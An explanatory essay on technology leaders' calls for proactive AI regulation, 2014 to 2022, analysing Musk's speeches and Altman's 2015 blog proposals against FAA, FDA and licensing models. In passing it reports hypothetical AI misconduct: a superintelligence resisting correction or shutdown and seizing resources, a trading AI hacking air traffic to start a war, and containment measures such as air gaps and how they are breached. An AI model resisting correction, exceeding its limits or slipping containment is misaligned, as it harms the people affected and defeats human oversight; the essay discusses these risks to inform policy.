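# Technology leaders' calls for proactive AI regulation, 2014 to 2022

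## What does it mean to regulate AI before it does harm, and who was asking for it?

Proactive regulation means setting rules for a technology before it does the harm they are meant to prevent. Between 2014 and 2022, a handful of technology executives asked governments to regulate advanced artificial intelligence (AI) this way. The best known are Elon Musk, who runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Altman made his request in two posts on his personal blog in early 2015, and Musk made his most famous one to a meeting of US state governors in July 2017. ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so both men wanted rules for a technology that few of their listeners had used and that did not exist in the form they feared.

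### Before the harm and after it

Most safety rules are made after harm has occurred, an approach called reactive regulation. Musk described the usual sequence to the governors: bad things happen, the public protests, companies resist, and after many years a government sets up an agency (transcript in the e-Discovery Team's *Elon Musk Governor's Interview*).

The rules on who may fly an airliner are an ordinary example of regulation that followed harm. On 12 February 2009, the crew of a Colgan Air turboprop approaching Buffalo, New York, let it slow down too far, reacted wrongly to the stall warning and lost control. Everyone aboard and one person on the ground died. Congress passed a law on pilot qualifications in 2010, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued the detailed rule on 15 July 2013, almost four and a half years after the crash. Co-pilots now needed an airline transport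 pilot certificate, as captains already did, which normally takes 1,500 hours of flying. In *Pilot Certification and Qualification Requirements for Air Carrier Operations* (2013), the FAA counted 58 accidents from the fiscal years 2001 to 2010, with 99 deaths, that the new requirements could have prevented. One benefit of the delay was that the FAA could design the new training around mistakes identified in accident reports, such as those crews made when recovering from a stall or flying in icing conditions.

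By contrast, a company may not sell a drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*. Meadows (2006), in *Promoting Safe & Effective Drugs for 100 Years*, traces how the burden of proof moved to the seller. Under a 1906 law, the government had to show that a label was false or misleading before it could take a product off the market. From 1938, the maker had to show that a drug was safe before selling it, though an application took effect automatically if the agency did not act in time. From 1962, the maker also had to prove that the drug worked, and no new drug could be sold without the agency's explicit approval.

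American drug law requires a review of each new drug before it is sold, but Congress wrote that law in response to disasters. It passed the 1938 law only after 107 people, many of them children, had died from Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine that contained a chemical relative of antifreeze. The 1962 law followed the news about thalidomide, a sleeping pill that doctors linked to birth defects in thousands of babies in Western Europe. That is why Musk could list faulty drugs with car accidents and plane crashes as harms that came before the rules. For AI, he and Altman wanted the regulatory framework in place before the first disaster.

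### What a rule attaches to

A legislator regulating AI has to choose what the rules will cover. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) distinguish rules on the uses of AI, on the models (the trained programs at the core of AI systems) and on the companies that build the models.

Use-based regulation governs what people do with AI, such as approving loans, choosing job applicants or recognising faces. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have made businesses write a risk plan and an impact assessment for any AI system whose decisions could materially affect a person's access to things like insurance, education or a job. Such duties apply to banks, hospitals and employers as well as software firms.

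Model-based regulation resembles drug approval in that its duties attach to a particular product, but with AI the drafter must first decide which models count. Drafters usually set a compute threshold, so that the law applies to models trained with more than a given amount of computation. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The threshold was a rough proxy for danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from the same month, which beat many larger models at programming and mathematics and which the bill would almost certainly have missed.

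Bank regulation shows how a rule on the developer works. Many of a bank's duties depend on its type and size, because a failure in its procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. By contrast, a pill already sold does not normally become riskier because of what its maker does next. Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI companies are more like banks, and they sketch a law that would apply to any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research into broadly capable AI. Such a law could cover conduct that has little to do with any single model, such as how a company vets its staff or protects its technical secrets from foreign theft.

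Musk and Altman were both talking about the building of powerful AI, which puts their requests among the rules on models and developers.

Licensing is one way to write such a rule. Developers must hold a permit, which the government can withdraw, to build or release certain systems. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, contrasts this with liability, which holds a company responsible for damage after it happens. A government could require a licence when a company assembles the computing hardware, when it trains the model, when it releases the model to users, or at all three points. Smith illustrates the full version with Microsoft, which supplies OpenAI with computing power. Microsoft would need a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI would need separate licences to train a model there and to release it. To get and keep these licences, the companies might have to protect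 the model from theft, test it for dangerous abilities and monitor it after release. Requiring a licence only at release would leave a gap, because a rival state could steal a model from an insecure data centre as soon as the company had trained it.

### Two executives and the AI of 2015

In 2014 neither man ran an AI laboratory. Musk was chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, which both already answered to federal regulators. He had also invested in two AI companies, Vicarious and DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. That June, Musk told CNBC that he was not looking for a return but liked to "just keep an eye on what's going on" (Weiss, 2014, *Elon Musk*). The same year he joined the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge research centre on threats to humanity's survival.

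Altman's business was start-ups. In 2014 he became president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley firm that funds and coaches very young companies, taking over from its co-founder. *Sam Altman for President* (Graham, 2014) announced the change that February. Altman had some familiarity with AI from his time in Stanford's AI laboratory as a student. He and Musk helped found OpenAI in December 2015, after Altman's two blog posts and Musk's first public remarks on regulation.

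The AI of the time did some tasks impressively. Programs could write captions for photographs of complicated scenes and learn to play a video game using only the screen image and the controls. Altman wrote in *Machine intelligence, part 2* that both results were better than he had expected, and he was surprised at how little they impressed other people. *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* lists the best-known game player, a DeepMind program with superhuman scores at several Atari games, beside the DeepMind program that beat a world champion at Go in 2016. But each trained program did only the one kind of task its builders had set it. Altman counted unsupervised learning, in which a program finds patterns in unlabelled data, among the weak points, and he thought it was probably a critical part of reproducing human intelligence.

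Two terms describe the more capable AI that people were worried about. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks people can. Superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) is Altman's 2015 term for machine intelligence that exceeds human ability, close to what is now called superintelligence. A chess program that beats every human player is neither, because it can only play chess. Altman chose "machine" over "artificial" because, as he complained in a footnote to *Machine intelligence, part 1*, "artificial" made it sound unreal or not very good.

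Altman guessed that SMI was probably still decades away. He suggested that readers could make their own estimate by working out when computers would be able to simulate the signals in a human brain. The brain has about 100 trillion connections between its cells, and an average cell fires about five times a second, which comes to some 5 × 10¹⁴ signals a second. This calculation covers only the hardware. Someone would also have to find the right algorithms, and Altman offered no similar calculation for that. In the first post he wrote that researchers might be completely off track or might be one algorithm away.

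The long-term danger had become a subject of conversation largely through the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in Britain in July 2014 and in the United States that September. Bostrom did not claim to know when machines would match people in general ability, but he argued that once one did, another that far exceeded them would probably follow quickly. Whatever that machine's final goal, it would be helped by staying switched on, gaining resources and stopping anyone from changing its aims, so it would resist correction even without malice towards people. He also argued that most goals that sound harmless have unwanted results when a programmer turns them into exact instructions, so the makers of such a machine would have to solve the problem of control before they switched the first one on.

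Bostrom's book bears on proactive regulation because its scenario allows no second attempt. An aviation regulator can learn from a crash because the regulator and everyone else are still able to do better afterward.

The book reached readers well outside philosophy. It was on the *New York Times* list of best-selling science books in August 2014, the month Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Altman called it the best thing he had seen on the topic, and Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates recommended it in March 2015.

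### The statements, 2014 to 2023

The remarks in Musk's first entry in the table below were unplanned. According to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he was answering an audience question at a conference for the centenary of aerospace studies at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Altman had promised readers that his second blog post would follow a day after the first, but VentureBeat's report suggests it came the following week. Dataconomy's *Y Combinator’s Sam Altman Jumps on AI Regulation Bandwagon* (2015) places it in the week of 6 March. Musk addressed the governors on the last day of their summer meeting in Providence, Rhode Island. Within three weeks, Korosec's *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reported a milder version of his request.

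In 2023 Altman testified at a Senate hearing as chief executive of OpenAI (Hendrix, 2023, *Transcript*). He asked for an agency that could grant and revoke licences, according to the Christian Science Monitor's *ChatGPT CEO to Congress* (2023). Six days after the hearing, OpenAI published its own proposals on superintelligence.

| Date | Speaker | Audience | Request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2014 | Musk | Aerospace conference at MIT | Some regulatory oversight, perhaps national and international |
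| Late February 2015 | Altman | Readers of his blog | None yet; the post explains why people should fear SMI |
| Early March 2015 | Altman | Readers of his blog | Government regulation of SMI development, with a new US agency |
| 15 July 2017 | Musk | US state governors | Proactive regulation, with regulators able to slow every developer at once |
| Early August 2017 | Musk | Public remarks | Governments should study AI |
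| August 2017 | Musk and 115 other company founders | United Nations talks on conventional weapons | Protection against lethal autonomous weapons |
| March 2018 | Musk | South by Southwest festival, Austin, Texas | A public body with insight into AI development, then oversight of it |
| February 2020 | Musk | Twitter | Regulation of every organisation developing advanced AI, Tesla included |
| March 2023 | Musk, among many signatories | Open letter to AI laboratories | A six-month pause in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 |
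| 16 May 2023 | Altman | US Senate Judiciary subcommittee | An agency that licenses the most powerful systems and can withdraw the licence |
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI | Readers of the company's website | Coordination among leading developers and a new oversight body |
| September 2023 | Musk | Closed forum of US senators | A federal "referee" for AI |

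## What oversight did Elon Musk propose between 2014 and 2022?

Musk called for government oversight of AI at least nine times between 2014 and 2022, usually in speech and often in answer to a question. Unlike Altman, he never wrote up a proposal, and he did not call for the same thing every time.

### MIT, October 2014

Musk's most tentative proposal came at MIT on 24 October 2014. He said AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat. Live Science quoted him as leaning more and more towards "some regulatory oversight", "maybe" both within countries and between them, to keep people from doing something very foolish. He did not name an agency, a rule or a type of AI. Three days later, Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, reported that Musk had called for an international regulatory framework, which is much firmer than what he said.

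Kedmey's headline came from another part of the answer, where Musk compared the makers of AI to the man in old stories who is sure he can control the demon with his pentagram and holy water, but turns out to be wrong. The comparison suggests a weak argument for regulation. A developer's confidence in his own safeguards is poor evidence that they work, so someone else should check them.

### The governors' meeting, July 2017

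Musk had stopped hedging about oversight by the time he spoke to the governors in Providence. Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, interviewed him for most of an hour, largely about cars, solar power and space. AI came up because Sandoval asked whether robots would take everybody's jobs.

Musk's call for AI regulation carries some weight because he was generally wary of regulation. Earlier in the session he had warned that regulations are "immortal" unless somebody goes and kills them, and he told the governors about old state rules that made a person with a lantern walk a hundred paces ahead of every motor car. AppleMagazine's *Elon Musk Talks Cars And Humanity's Fate With Governors* (2017) reports that he also asked some of them to lift the state laws that stop Tesla selling cars directly to customers. It is not clear, though, that AI regulation would have hurt him much. He expected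 most AI companies to "squawk" about stifled innovation, but "not mine".

Neither of the two transcripts in circulation is official, so the wording needs a check. The Singju Post and e-Discovery Team versions agree, to within a word or so, on the sentences central to the argument. So do the quotations in *Elon Musk Says Artificial Intelligence Is the 'Greatest Risk We Face'* (Morris, 2017), published the same afternoon. Morris quotes Musk as claiming "access" to the most cutting-edge AI where both transcripts have "exposure", but the difference doesn't affect the argument. A more important problem is that the e-Discovery Team called its transcript full but left out the governors' own questions, and Musk described the agency he wanted when answering them. The name "Federal Artificial Intelligence Administration" in GeekWire's report was the reporter's invention.

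His main argument had three steps:

1. Governments normally regulate an industry only after it has hurt people, and then only after years of resistance from companies.
2. Cars, aircraft, drugs and bad food hurt some people without threatening society as a whole, whereas AI is a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization".
3. With AI, then, a government that waits for the harm will act too late.

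History mostly supports Musk's claim that regulation tends to follow disasters, as the crash near Buffalo and the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths illustrate. His argument depends mostly on his second claim, that AI could end civilisation, and he gave little support for it. He cited his own exposure to advanced AI and some recent results. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could by then beat the top 50 players at once, and simulated or real robots could learn to walk within hours. These are reasons to think AI was improving fast, but not that it could end civilisation.

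Musk gave an example of how the harm might happen. Someone tells an AI to maximise the value of a share portfolio. It buys defence stocks, bets against consumer goods and then tries to start a war, for instance by hacking an airline's routing system, sending a passenger jet over a war zone and tipping off the combatants that an enemy aircraft is overhead. Musk had in mind the Malaysia Airlines jet shot down over Ukraine in 2014, though he stressed that he did not think an AI was responsible. The example illustrates Bostrom's point about harmless-sounding goals quite well, without involving killer robots. But unless the war were nuclear, most of the world would survive and governments could still pass laws afterwards, which contradicts the second step of the argument.

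The third step also relies on an assumption Musk did not state, that no smaller accident will come first and give fair warning. If one did, and early enough, ordinary reactive regulation might work.

He put the point better a year later on Joe Rogan's podcast, using the example of seat belts, which he thought the car industry had resisted for more than a decade although the numbers were obvious. With AI, he said, "You can't take 10 years from the point at which it's dangerous." This version of the argument requires only that the time between AI becoming visibly dangerous and AI escaping control be shorter than the time a government needs to act, not that the first accident be the last. After the Buffalo crash, the detailed rule on pilots took almost four and a half years, even though the FAA had existed for half a century by then. A country with no AI agency would presumably be slower. The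 argument depends on how long the dangerous period would last, and Musk never gave a figure for that.

Musk's argument about timing may also be a reason to create an agency before anyone knows what it should require. When John Hickenlooper of Colorado asked what leaders should do, Musk told him to learn as much as possible first. Doug Ducey of Arizona, who had spent much of his time in office cutting regulation, then asked what rules Musk had in mind beyond "slow down". Musk wanted "a standard regulatory agency" that would first gain insight into what AI developers were doing and, once it understood the situation, make rules to protect the public.

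### The race argument

In his answer to Sandoval, Musk had made a much stronger request, that regulators tell every company to pause until they were convinced that AI was safe. He based this on a separate argument about competition. If a company holds back while its competitor builds AI, he said, "they will crush you", so every company builds. He imagined shareholders demanding to know why their company was not going faster. Regulators would therefore have to impose the pause "for all the teams in the game".

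The power to impose a pause resembles the approval that American law requires for new drugs, and it goes far beyond gaining insight. Musk presumably intended the pause for the agency's later years, though he did not say so.

Game theorists call this kind of trap a prisoner's dilemma: each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had defected. Musk gave no numbers, so these are invented. Two firms, A and B, are building the same kind of AI for a market worth 12. If they move at the same speed, they split the market. If one races while the other pauses for safety checks, the racer takes the whole market. Each firm that races also makes an accident more likely, and that added risk costs A and B 4 each on average.

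| | Firm B pauses | Firm B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A pauses** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −4, B gets 8 |
| **Firm A races** | A gets 8, B gets −4 | A gets −2, B gets −2 |

If B pauses, A gets 6 by pausing and 8 by racing (the whole market, less 4 for the risk). If B races, A gets −4 by pausing, because it loses the market and still bears the risk B creates, and −2 by racing (half the market, less 8 for the risk that both create). Racing is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get −2 each, though they would each have got 6 if both had paused.

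A promise to pause does not help, because each firm still gains 2 by breaking it, but a penalty can. If a regulator fines any firm 5 for going ahead without permission, racing brings 3 against a rival that pauses and −7 against a rival that races, so pausing is better in both cases. Any fine above 2 would be enough if the regulator caught every offender. If it caught only one in four, the fine would have to exceed 8. The insight that Musk stressed as a first stage is therefore also necessary for enforcing a pause, since the regulator must be able to see who is building what.

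In 2018, after Musk pointed out that he had no power to regulate other companies, Rogan wondered whether companies might agree among themselves, as they do about not dumping toxic waste in the ocean. The conversation changed subject before Musk gave an opinion, but judging from the table, such an agreement would probably need someone to enforce it.

Musk's two arguments are in tension, however. In the table, racing is a firm's better choice only while the risk added by each racer lowers a firm's payoff by less than 6. Above that, a firm that understood the risk would stop voluntarily. An accident that ended civilisation would also destroy the firm and its shareholders, so if everyone in the industry had shared Musk's view of the danger, there would have been much less of a race to regulate. The exception is a firm convinced that its rival will cause the accident anyway, since it gains nothing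 by holding back. The race argument therefore depends mostly on firms believing that the danger is slight. Musk did think that people failed to appreciate the danger, and he predicted that they would be "extremely afraid" once they were aware of it. If he was right, good information might achieve part of what regulation would, by changing what firms think they stand to lose.

The table also leaves out everyone who does not own shares in A or B. If the public bore the whole cost of an accident, the firms would get 6 each whether they both raced or both paused, so they would have no reason to want a rule. Musk's remark that regulation serves "the public good" applies to that case, but his point about competitors does not.

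A binding rule changes the result, but how much it changes depends on whom it binds and how good the safety checks are:

| Situation | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| No rule, and both race | −2 | −2 |
| A rule binds both, and the checks remove all the danger | 6 | 6 |
| A rule binds both, and the checks remove half the danger | 2 | 2 |
| A rule binds only A, and B races from abroad | −4 | 8 |

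In the last row, firm A does worse than it would with no rule, although the danger has halved. Musk anticipated the objection about China and dismissed it. He told Ducey that companies always threaten to leave, but that Boeing and the car makers build in America and only a really overbearing regime would drive them out. That may well be true, but it answers only the worry about American firms moving. A Chinese developer that is already in China is firm B. Aviation regulators have power over foreign manufacturers, which need American certification to sell to American airlines. An AI regulator would lack that power over a foreign laboratory, which could build a dangerous system without selling anything in the United States.

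Allison Duettmann, a researcher at the Foresight Institute in California, saw the same incentive but drew a gloomier conclusion. She told Preliasco (2018), in *Our Last Innovation?*, that once some players are developing AI, every other player has an immediate reason to develop AGI. She thought it would be impossible to stop states or corporations from doing this, and that the remaining option was to make sure they did it responsibly. Musk's only answer to this problem was international regulation, an idea he had suggested at MIT but did not develop in Providence.

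Under Musk's scheme, companies may proceed when "the regulators are convinced that it's safe", but he did not say what should convince them. The third row suggests that even a mediocre test would be worth having, as 2 each is better than −2. A regulator can also be too cautious. If it were never convinced, neither firm would sell anything and the public would lose whatever good the product might have done. Musk told the governors that he was "against over-regulation for sure", but that doesn't help a regulator decide when to approve a product.

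### From the earnings call to Tesla's AI Day

On 2 August 2017, less than three weeks after Providence, Musk explained his position to investors on Tesla's earnings call (*TSLA Q2 2017 Earnings Call*, 2017). After Deutsche Bank analyst Rod Lache remarked in passing on whether AI or autonomous vehicles were harder, Musk said he was "terrified of AI". He said the government should at least have insight into anything that puts the public at risk, and that "insight is different from oversight". Once the government understood what was going on, he said, it could decide which rules were appropriate. He denied wanting to stop the development of AI and said it would have great benefits.

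Korosec read this as an attempt to dial things back, which is partly right. Musk kept the order he had given Ducey in July, with insight first and rules afterwards, but he no longer mentioned the pause. He had not strictly contradicted himself, since holding companies back until a regulator is satisfied is different from stopping them for good. Still, someone who heard only the earnings call would not have guessed that he wanted regulators to be able to hold up every AI company at once.

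On 11 August 2017, Musk tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", which was then threatening to fire missiles towards Guam. Segarra (2017) reports in *Elon Musk: AI Poses 'Vastly More Risk Than North Korea'* that he also wanted governments to regulate AI as they do anything else that could endanger the public. The founders' letter on autonomous weapons followed later that month.

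At the South by Southwest festival in March 2018, Musk brought together the insight and oversight he had earlier distinguished, calling for a public body with "insight and then oversight to confirm that everyone is developing AI safely". His wording again covered every developer, as his race argument had, and implied that somebody would check their work. The Irish Times quoted him as saying that he was not normally an advocate of regulation. It also quoted him making a new comparison, that AI was a far greater threat than nuclear arms and no one would suggest letting just anyone build a nuclear warhead. According to MedCity News (2018), he called AI experts who were not worried "fools".

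By September he sounded defeated. The Singju Post's transcript of the Rogan podcast has him saying that he had tried for years to get people to slow AI down and regulate it, that "This was futile" and that "Nobody listened". Alphr's *Elon Musk warns AI is "outside of human control"* quotes the same lines. He listed President Obama, Congress and a meeting of "all 50 governors" among those he had warned, though the National Governors Association's *NGA 2017 Summer Meeting* (2017) gives the attendance as more than 30. He now said he had suggested to them a government committee that would gain insight and then perhaps make or propose rules, a much smaller step than creating an agency that can halt an industry.

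Musk told Rogan that the most likely early danger was people using AI as a weapon against each other, a slight shift from Providence, where he had dwelt on AI that did harm in pursuit of its own instructions. A safety inspector at an AI company could perhaps catch an AI of that kind. But an AI used as a weapon would be working exactly as its owner wished, and a government agency might be a poor check on it if the owner were a government. On the show, Musk put the most hope in his company Neuralink, which he said would give people a fast connection between brain and computer so that they could merge with AI instead of competing with it.

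In November 2019, on episode 49 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Musk proposed a larger version of the government agency he had called for earlier, one that "oversees anything related to AI" to confirm that it posed no risk to public safety. The clip *Elon Musk: Regulation of AI Safety* has the full answer. He compared the agency's job to a referee's, and his models were the Food and Drug Administration, the FAA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets safety standards for cars. He returned to the example of seat belts and guessed that hundreds of thousands of people had died because of the car industry's resistance. He also cited the tobacco industry as an example of regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to suit themselves. In both examples the companies wanted weaker rules or none. He did not discuss whether a large company might welcome a rule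 because its smaller rivals could not afford to comply.

The best-known of his later statements was a tweet of 17 February 2020, reproduced by Digital Trends (2020): "All orgs developing advanced AI should be regulated, including Tesla". He was responding to an *MIT Technology Review* article about OpenAI, which he had already left (The Next Web, 2020), and he also said that OpenAI should be more open. Asked whether he meant national or global regulation, he answered "Both", a firmer position than his "maybe" of 2014.

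The tweet was new in naming one of Musk's own companies and in applying the duty to organisations instead of products. The second change is close to the entity-based approach that Ball and Ramakrishnan would argue for five years later. The word "advanced" also narrowed the scope. Three months earlier, Musk had wanted oversight of anything related to AI, which, read literally, would include spam filters.

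Musk was still calling for AI regulation in the autumn of 2022, weeks before ChatGPT came out. Pressman (2022), in *Elon Musk Buried The Lede On Tesla AI Day*, reports that at Tesla's technical presentation Musk suggested that the company's Dojo supercomputer might one day make AGI possible, and that AI needed a regulatory agency like NHTSA or the FDA. Pressman founded a business that sells Tesla accessories, and he paraphrased most of what Musk said, so the details are uncertain.

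### The comparison with the FAA

Musk's comparison with the FAA did more than any of his others to make his request sound ordinary. He asked the governors to imagine offering people the chance to abolish the FAA and trust manufacturers not to cut corners in a quarter when profits were down. He said people would answer "Hell no," and he thought even extreme libertarians would agree.

This is a sound argument about incentives. Passengers cannot inspect an aircraft, and a manufacturer short of money has a reason to skimp, as does an AI company whose shareholders want it to hurry. Musk also had experience of regulation through SpaceX, which the FAA oversees, and he called being regulated "pretty irksome".

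The comparison with aviation gives less support to the claim that regulation must come before the harm. The FAA improves its rules by studying accident reports, as it did after the Buffalo crash, but an AI regulator founded in 2017 would have had no such reports to study. Aviation regulators can also require a wing to bear a certain load, and engineers can bend a test wing until it snaps. Nobody had an equivalent test for a program that might pursue an innocent goal by unexpected means. Even in aviation, which is easier to regulate, two Boeing 737 MAX jets crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after the FAA had left much of the work of certifying the model to Boeing's own employees.

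Musk moved between two arguments without noting the difference. The first is that AI is dangerous, so governments should regulate it as they regulate other dangerous things. This argument requires few assumptions, and the FAA is a good model for it. The second is that AI is unlike other dangerous things, so governments must depart from their usual practice and act first. This is the distinctive claim of his 2017 speech, and the FAA is more of a contrast to it than a model for it.

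The regulatory models Musk invoked at various times would give a regulator very different powers over an AI company. The FDA must approve a new drug before it goes into service, and the FAA must do the same for a new airliner design. American car makers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and NHTSA steps in afterwards, if necessary with a recall. Under the rule for nuclear warheads, which he also cited, private companies may not have them at all.

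Musk's example of a trading program shows how many details he left unspecified. If a hedge fund trained an AI to raise the value of a portfolio, the agency would oversee it under the formula he gave Fridman. Under the 2020 tweet, the agency would do so only if the fund were developing "advanced" AI. Musk did not define that term or propose a trigger like the compute thresholds in later bills. It is also unclear what an inspector would look for, since good returns on past share prices would not reveal that the program was prepared to start a war. Financial regulators already watch trading firms, and Musk never explained whether they would keep the job or hand it to the new agency. Nor did he say whether the agency could forbid the training of a system or only its release. The one power he described was holding everyone back until the regulators were satisfied, and he stopped mentioning it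 after Providence.

Musk's failure to propose detailed rules is partly excusable, because he wanted the government to learn about AI before regulating it, and a detailed test written in 2017 would probably have been a bad one. But he also never said whether private companies, including his own, would have to give a regulator access, even though they held most of the information about advanced AI that it would have wanted.

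## What oversight did Sam Altman propose in 2015?

In March 2015, two years before Musk met the governors, Altman suggested that companies working on superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) should periodically show regulators what their systems could do. This was one of five proposals in the second of his blog posts on machine intelligence. The proposals were more detailed than anything Musk offered, though Altman admitted that nobody yet knew how to carry out some of them.

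### A danger without malice

Altman explained in *Machine intelligence, part 1* why he wanted regulation. He called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He thought some other disasters, such as an engineered virus with a long incubation period and a high death rate, were more certain to happen but unlikely to kill everyone. He also said people already feared them.

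Altman argued that a superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) might wipe people out without hating them, because they were in its way. Programmers usually give a learning program a "fitness function", a score that it tries to raise. As in Bostrom's argument, an SMI with almost any goal could score higher by protecting itself and taking resources that people need. Altman compared this to washing our hands, which we do without any ill will towards the bacteria. He added that, as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, he had learned that programs often reach their goals in ways nobody predicted.

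The argument shows that an indifferent superhuman machine intelligence could be very dangerous, but a careful programmer would normally stop a program that was doing something odd and correct the score. Altman answered that there might be no time to do this. He wrote that progress could look slow and then "all of a sudden go vertical", though he allowed that it might instead be so gradual that people would barely notice.

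Altman called progress in machine intelligence "a double exponential function", but his reasoning doesn't establish this. He named two things that grow exponentially: the programs and computers that people make, and software that improves itself. Multiplying one exponential by another gives only a faster exponential (2ⁿ × 2ⁿ is 4ⁿ), whereas in a double exponential the exponent itself grows exponentially. Over five steps, 2ⁿ grows from 2 to 32, while 2^(2ⁿ) grows from 4 to about 4.3 billion. Self-improving software might grow that quickly, but only if each improvement made later ones come faster or have more effect. Each improvement might instead be harder to find than the last. Altman offered no evidence on which was more likely.

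Altman ended the post by criticizing people who agreed that SMI would be dangerous but thought it would never come or was "definitely very far off". He called this "sloppy, dangerous thinking". He also guessed that SMI was decades away, so he must have been objecting to their certainty.

### A new agency

In the second post, Altman gave three reasons why people who discussed the danger so rarely proposed solutions. He thought some were almost proud of believing that no machine would ever reproduce the workings of their brains, the problem was very hard, and there were more pressing ones. He proposed that the US government, and every other government, regulate the development of SMI. Like Musk, he generally thought that governments over-regulated technology, but he made an exception where humanity's survival was in question. Ideally, he wrote, regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed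 up the good guys", since a great deal might depend on the first SMI.

He wanted a new agency because, he said, the United States had "broken all trust with the tech community" over the previous couple of years. He gave no example, but Dataconomy took him to mean the conduct of the intelligence services and of the government in general. The most likely example is the surveillance that Edward Snowden, a former National Security Agency contractor, exposed in 2013, which included secretly tapping the links between Google's data centres.

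Creating a new agency would not have been enough to restore that trust. A company that showed officials its best system would want to know that the intelligence services could not see it too, and Altman suggested no legal barrier between the agency and those services. The agency would also have needed an act of Congress and staff able to judge AI systems, whom Google and its rivals were competing to hire. Altman himself had little faith in officials. That September, in Business Insider's *Y Combinator's Sam Altman* (2015), he called "incompetence of governance" the greatest threat to the country. This may be why he wanted a new agency, but it also makes it harder to see why he expected it to do better.

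Altman cited SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers, as a precedent for government control of private research. An Australian company developed it, but the US government classified it anyway. The precedent is narrow, because American law treats information about making nuclear material as secret whoever produces it, and no such law covered AI. It also fits badly with Altman's argument in *The Software Revolution*, written in February 2015, that governments could not make knowledge of dangerous technologies illegal "and hope it will work". None of his five proposals asks for secrecy, so he probably cited SILEX only to show that the state can sometimes intervene in private research.

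Altman wanted the regulations to cover both misuse, such as people using machine intelligence to attack financial markets or air traffic control, and accidents, in which a superhuman machine intelligence (SMI) behaves unpredictably after its developers build it. He expected the first serious dangers to come from people and SMI working together. Covering both misuse and accidents with one set of rules is difficult because a malicious developer will ignore a safety rule that a careless one may welcome.

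| Proposal | Limit or doubt that Altman attached |
|---|---|
| Observe progress, by looking for hidden projects and having companies show regulators their systems' abilities | Companies should not have to disclose their methods |
| Require safeguards during development, past "a certain checkpoint" | They would probably stop only accidental errors |
| Build operating rules into the first SMI | Nobody knew how to do this |
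| Fund research by groups that comply, especially safety research | None |
| Plan a long-term framework for living with SMI | Nobody had to settle it yet |

### Observing progress

Altman wanted regulators to look worldwide for any group that seemed to be training a significant machine intelligence or already getting help from one. He did not describe the signs. A trading firm that almost never lost money might be getting such help. To find groups training a machine intelligence, an agency might look at who was hiring researchers or buying computers.

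In 2015, AI training was hard to detect. As a student in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky had used two video-game graphics cards to train the program that won a 2012 image-recognition contest and set off the boom in this kind of AI. Altman had described an even harder problem in *The Software Revolution*. He wrote that building an atomic bomb takes the resources of a nation because enriching uranium uses huge amounts of energy, while an AI that could end human life might require only a few hundred people in an office building, with no equipment except laptops.

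If that was right, the new agency could not have been modeled on nuclear inspection, because there would be no equivalent of an enrichment plant to find. The agency would have had to rely on sources such as informants and intercepted messages. Intelligence services do that work, and their conduct was apparently the reason for proposing a new agency.

Having companies show officials their systems would have been much easier. An agency with a dozen competent staff could have started in 2015, asking companies to take part voluntarily if it had no power to compel them. DeepMind could have demonstrated its Atari player, giving officials a first-hand record to compare later systems with. Musk later called this "insight", and in Altman's version it is at least clear who has to provide it.

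Because companies could keep their methods secret, they would have had less reason to resist oversight. But an official who sees only what a system does in a demonstration will find it hard to judge what it might do elsewhere, as with Musk's hypothetical trading program.

Altman also did not define "periodically." An official who saw a system once a year would find it at most twice as capable each time if its ability doubled yearly, but up to 4,096 times as capable if it doubled monthly. Since Altman thought progress might suddenly speed up, he would have done better to ask companies to report whenever a system passed an agreed test.

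### Safeguards past a checkpoint

Altman proposed safeguards that would apply once AI development passed "a certain checkpoint", which he did not define. His examples were air-gapped computers, human approval of each step in self-improvement, and third-party code reviews.

An air-gapped computer has no connection to any outside network. A program on one cannot copy itself to other machines or use the internet to get money or help, and thieves cannot steal it remotely. Of the three safeguards, an agency could most easily have ordered this one in 2015, because armed forces and nuclear plants already used it. But air gaps can be breached. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, got into a plant that was cut off from the internet, probably on a USB stick. An air gap also makes sense only during development, because customers cannot use an air-gapped system over the internet.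 Altman did not discuss what should happen when a company wanted to release one.

OpenAI, which Altman now runs, has since adopted a similar measure. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, reports that the company banned internet access during this training after a series of incidents. The ban is probably milder than an air gap, because a training system without internet access may still be on a company's internal network. It is also the company's own policy, as is its use of sandboxes. *Managing frontier AI risk*, published by OpenAI, says the company contains models in these closed-off software environments during research.

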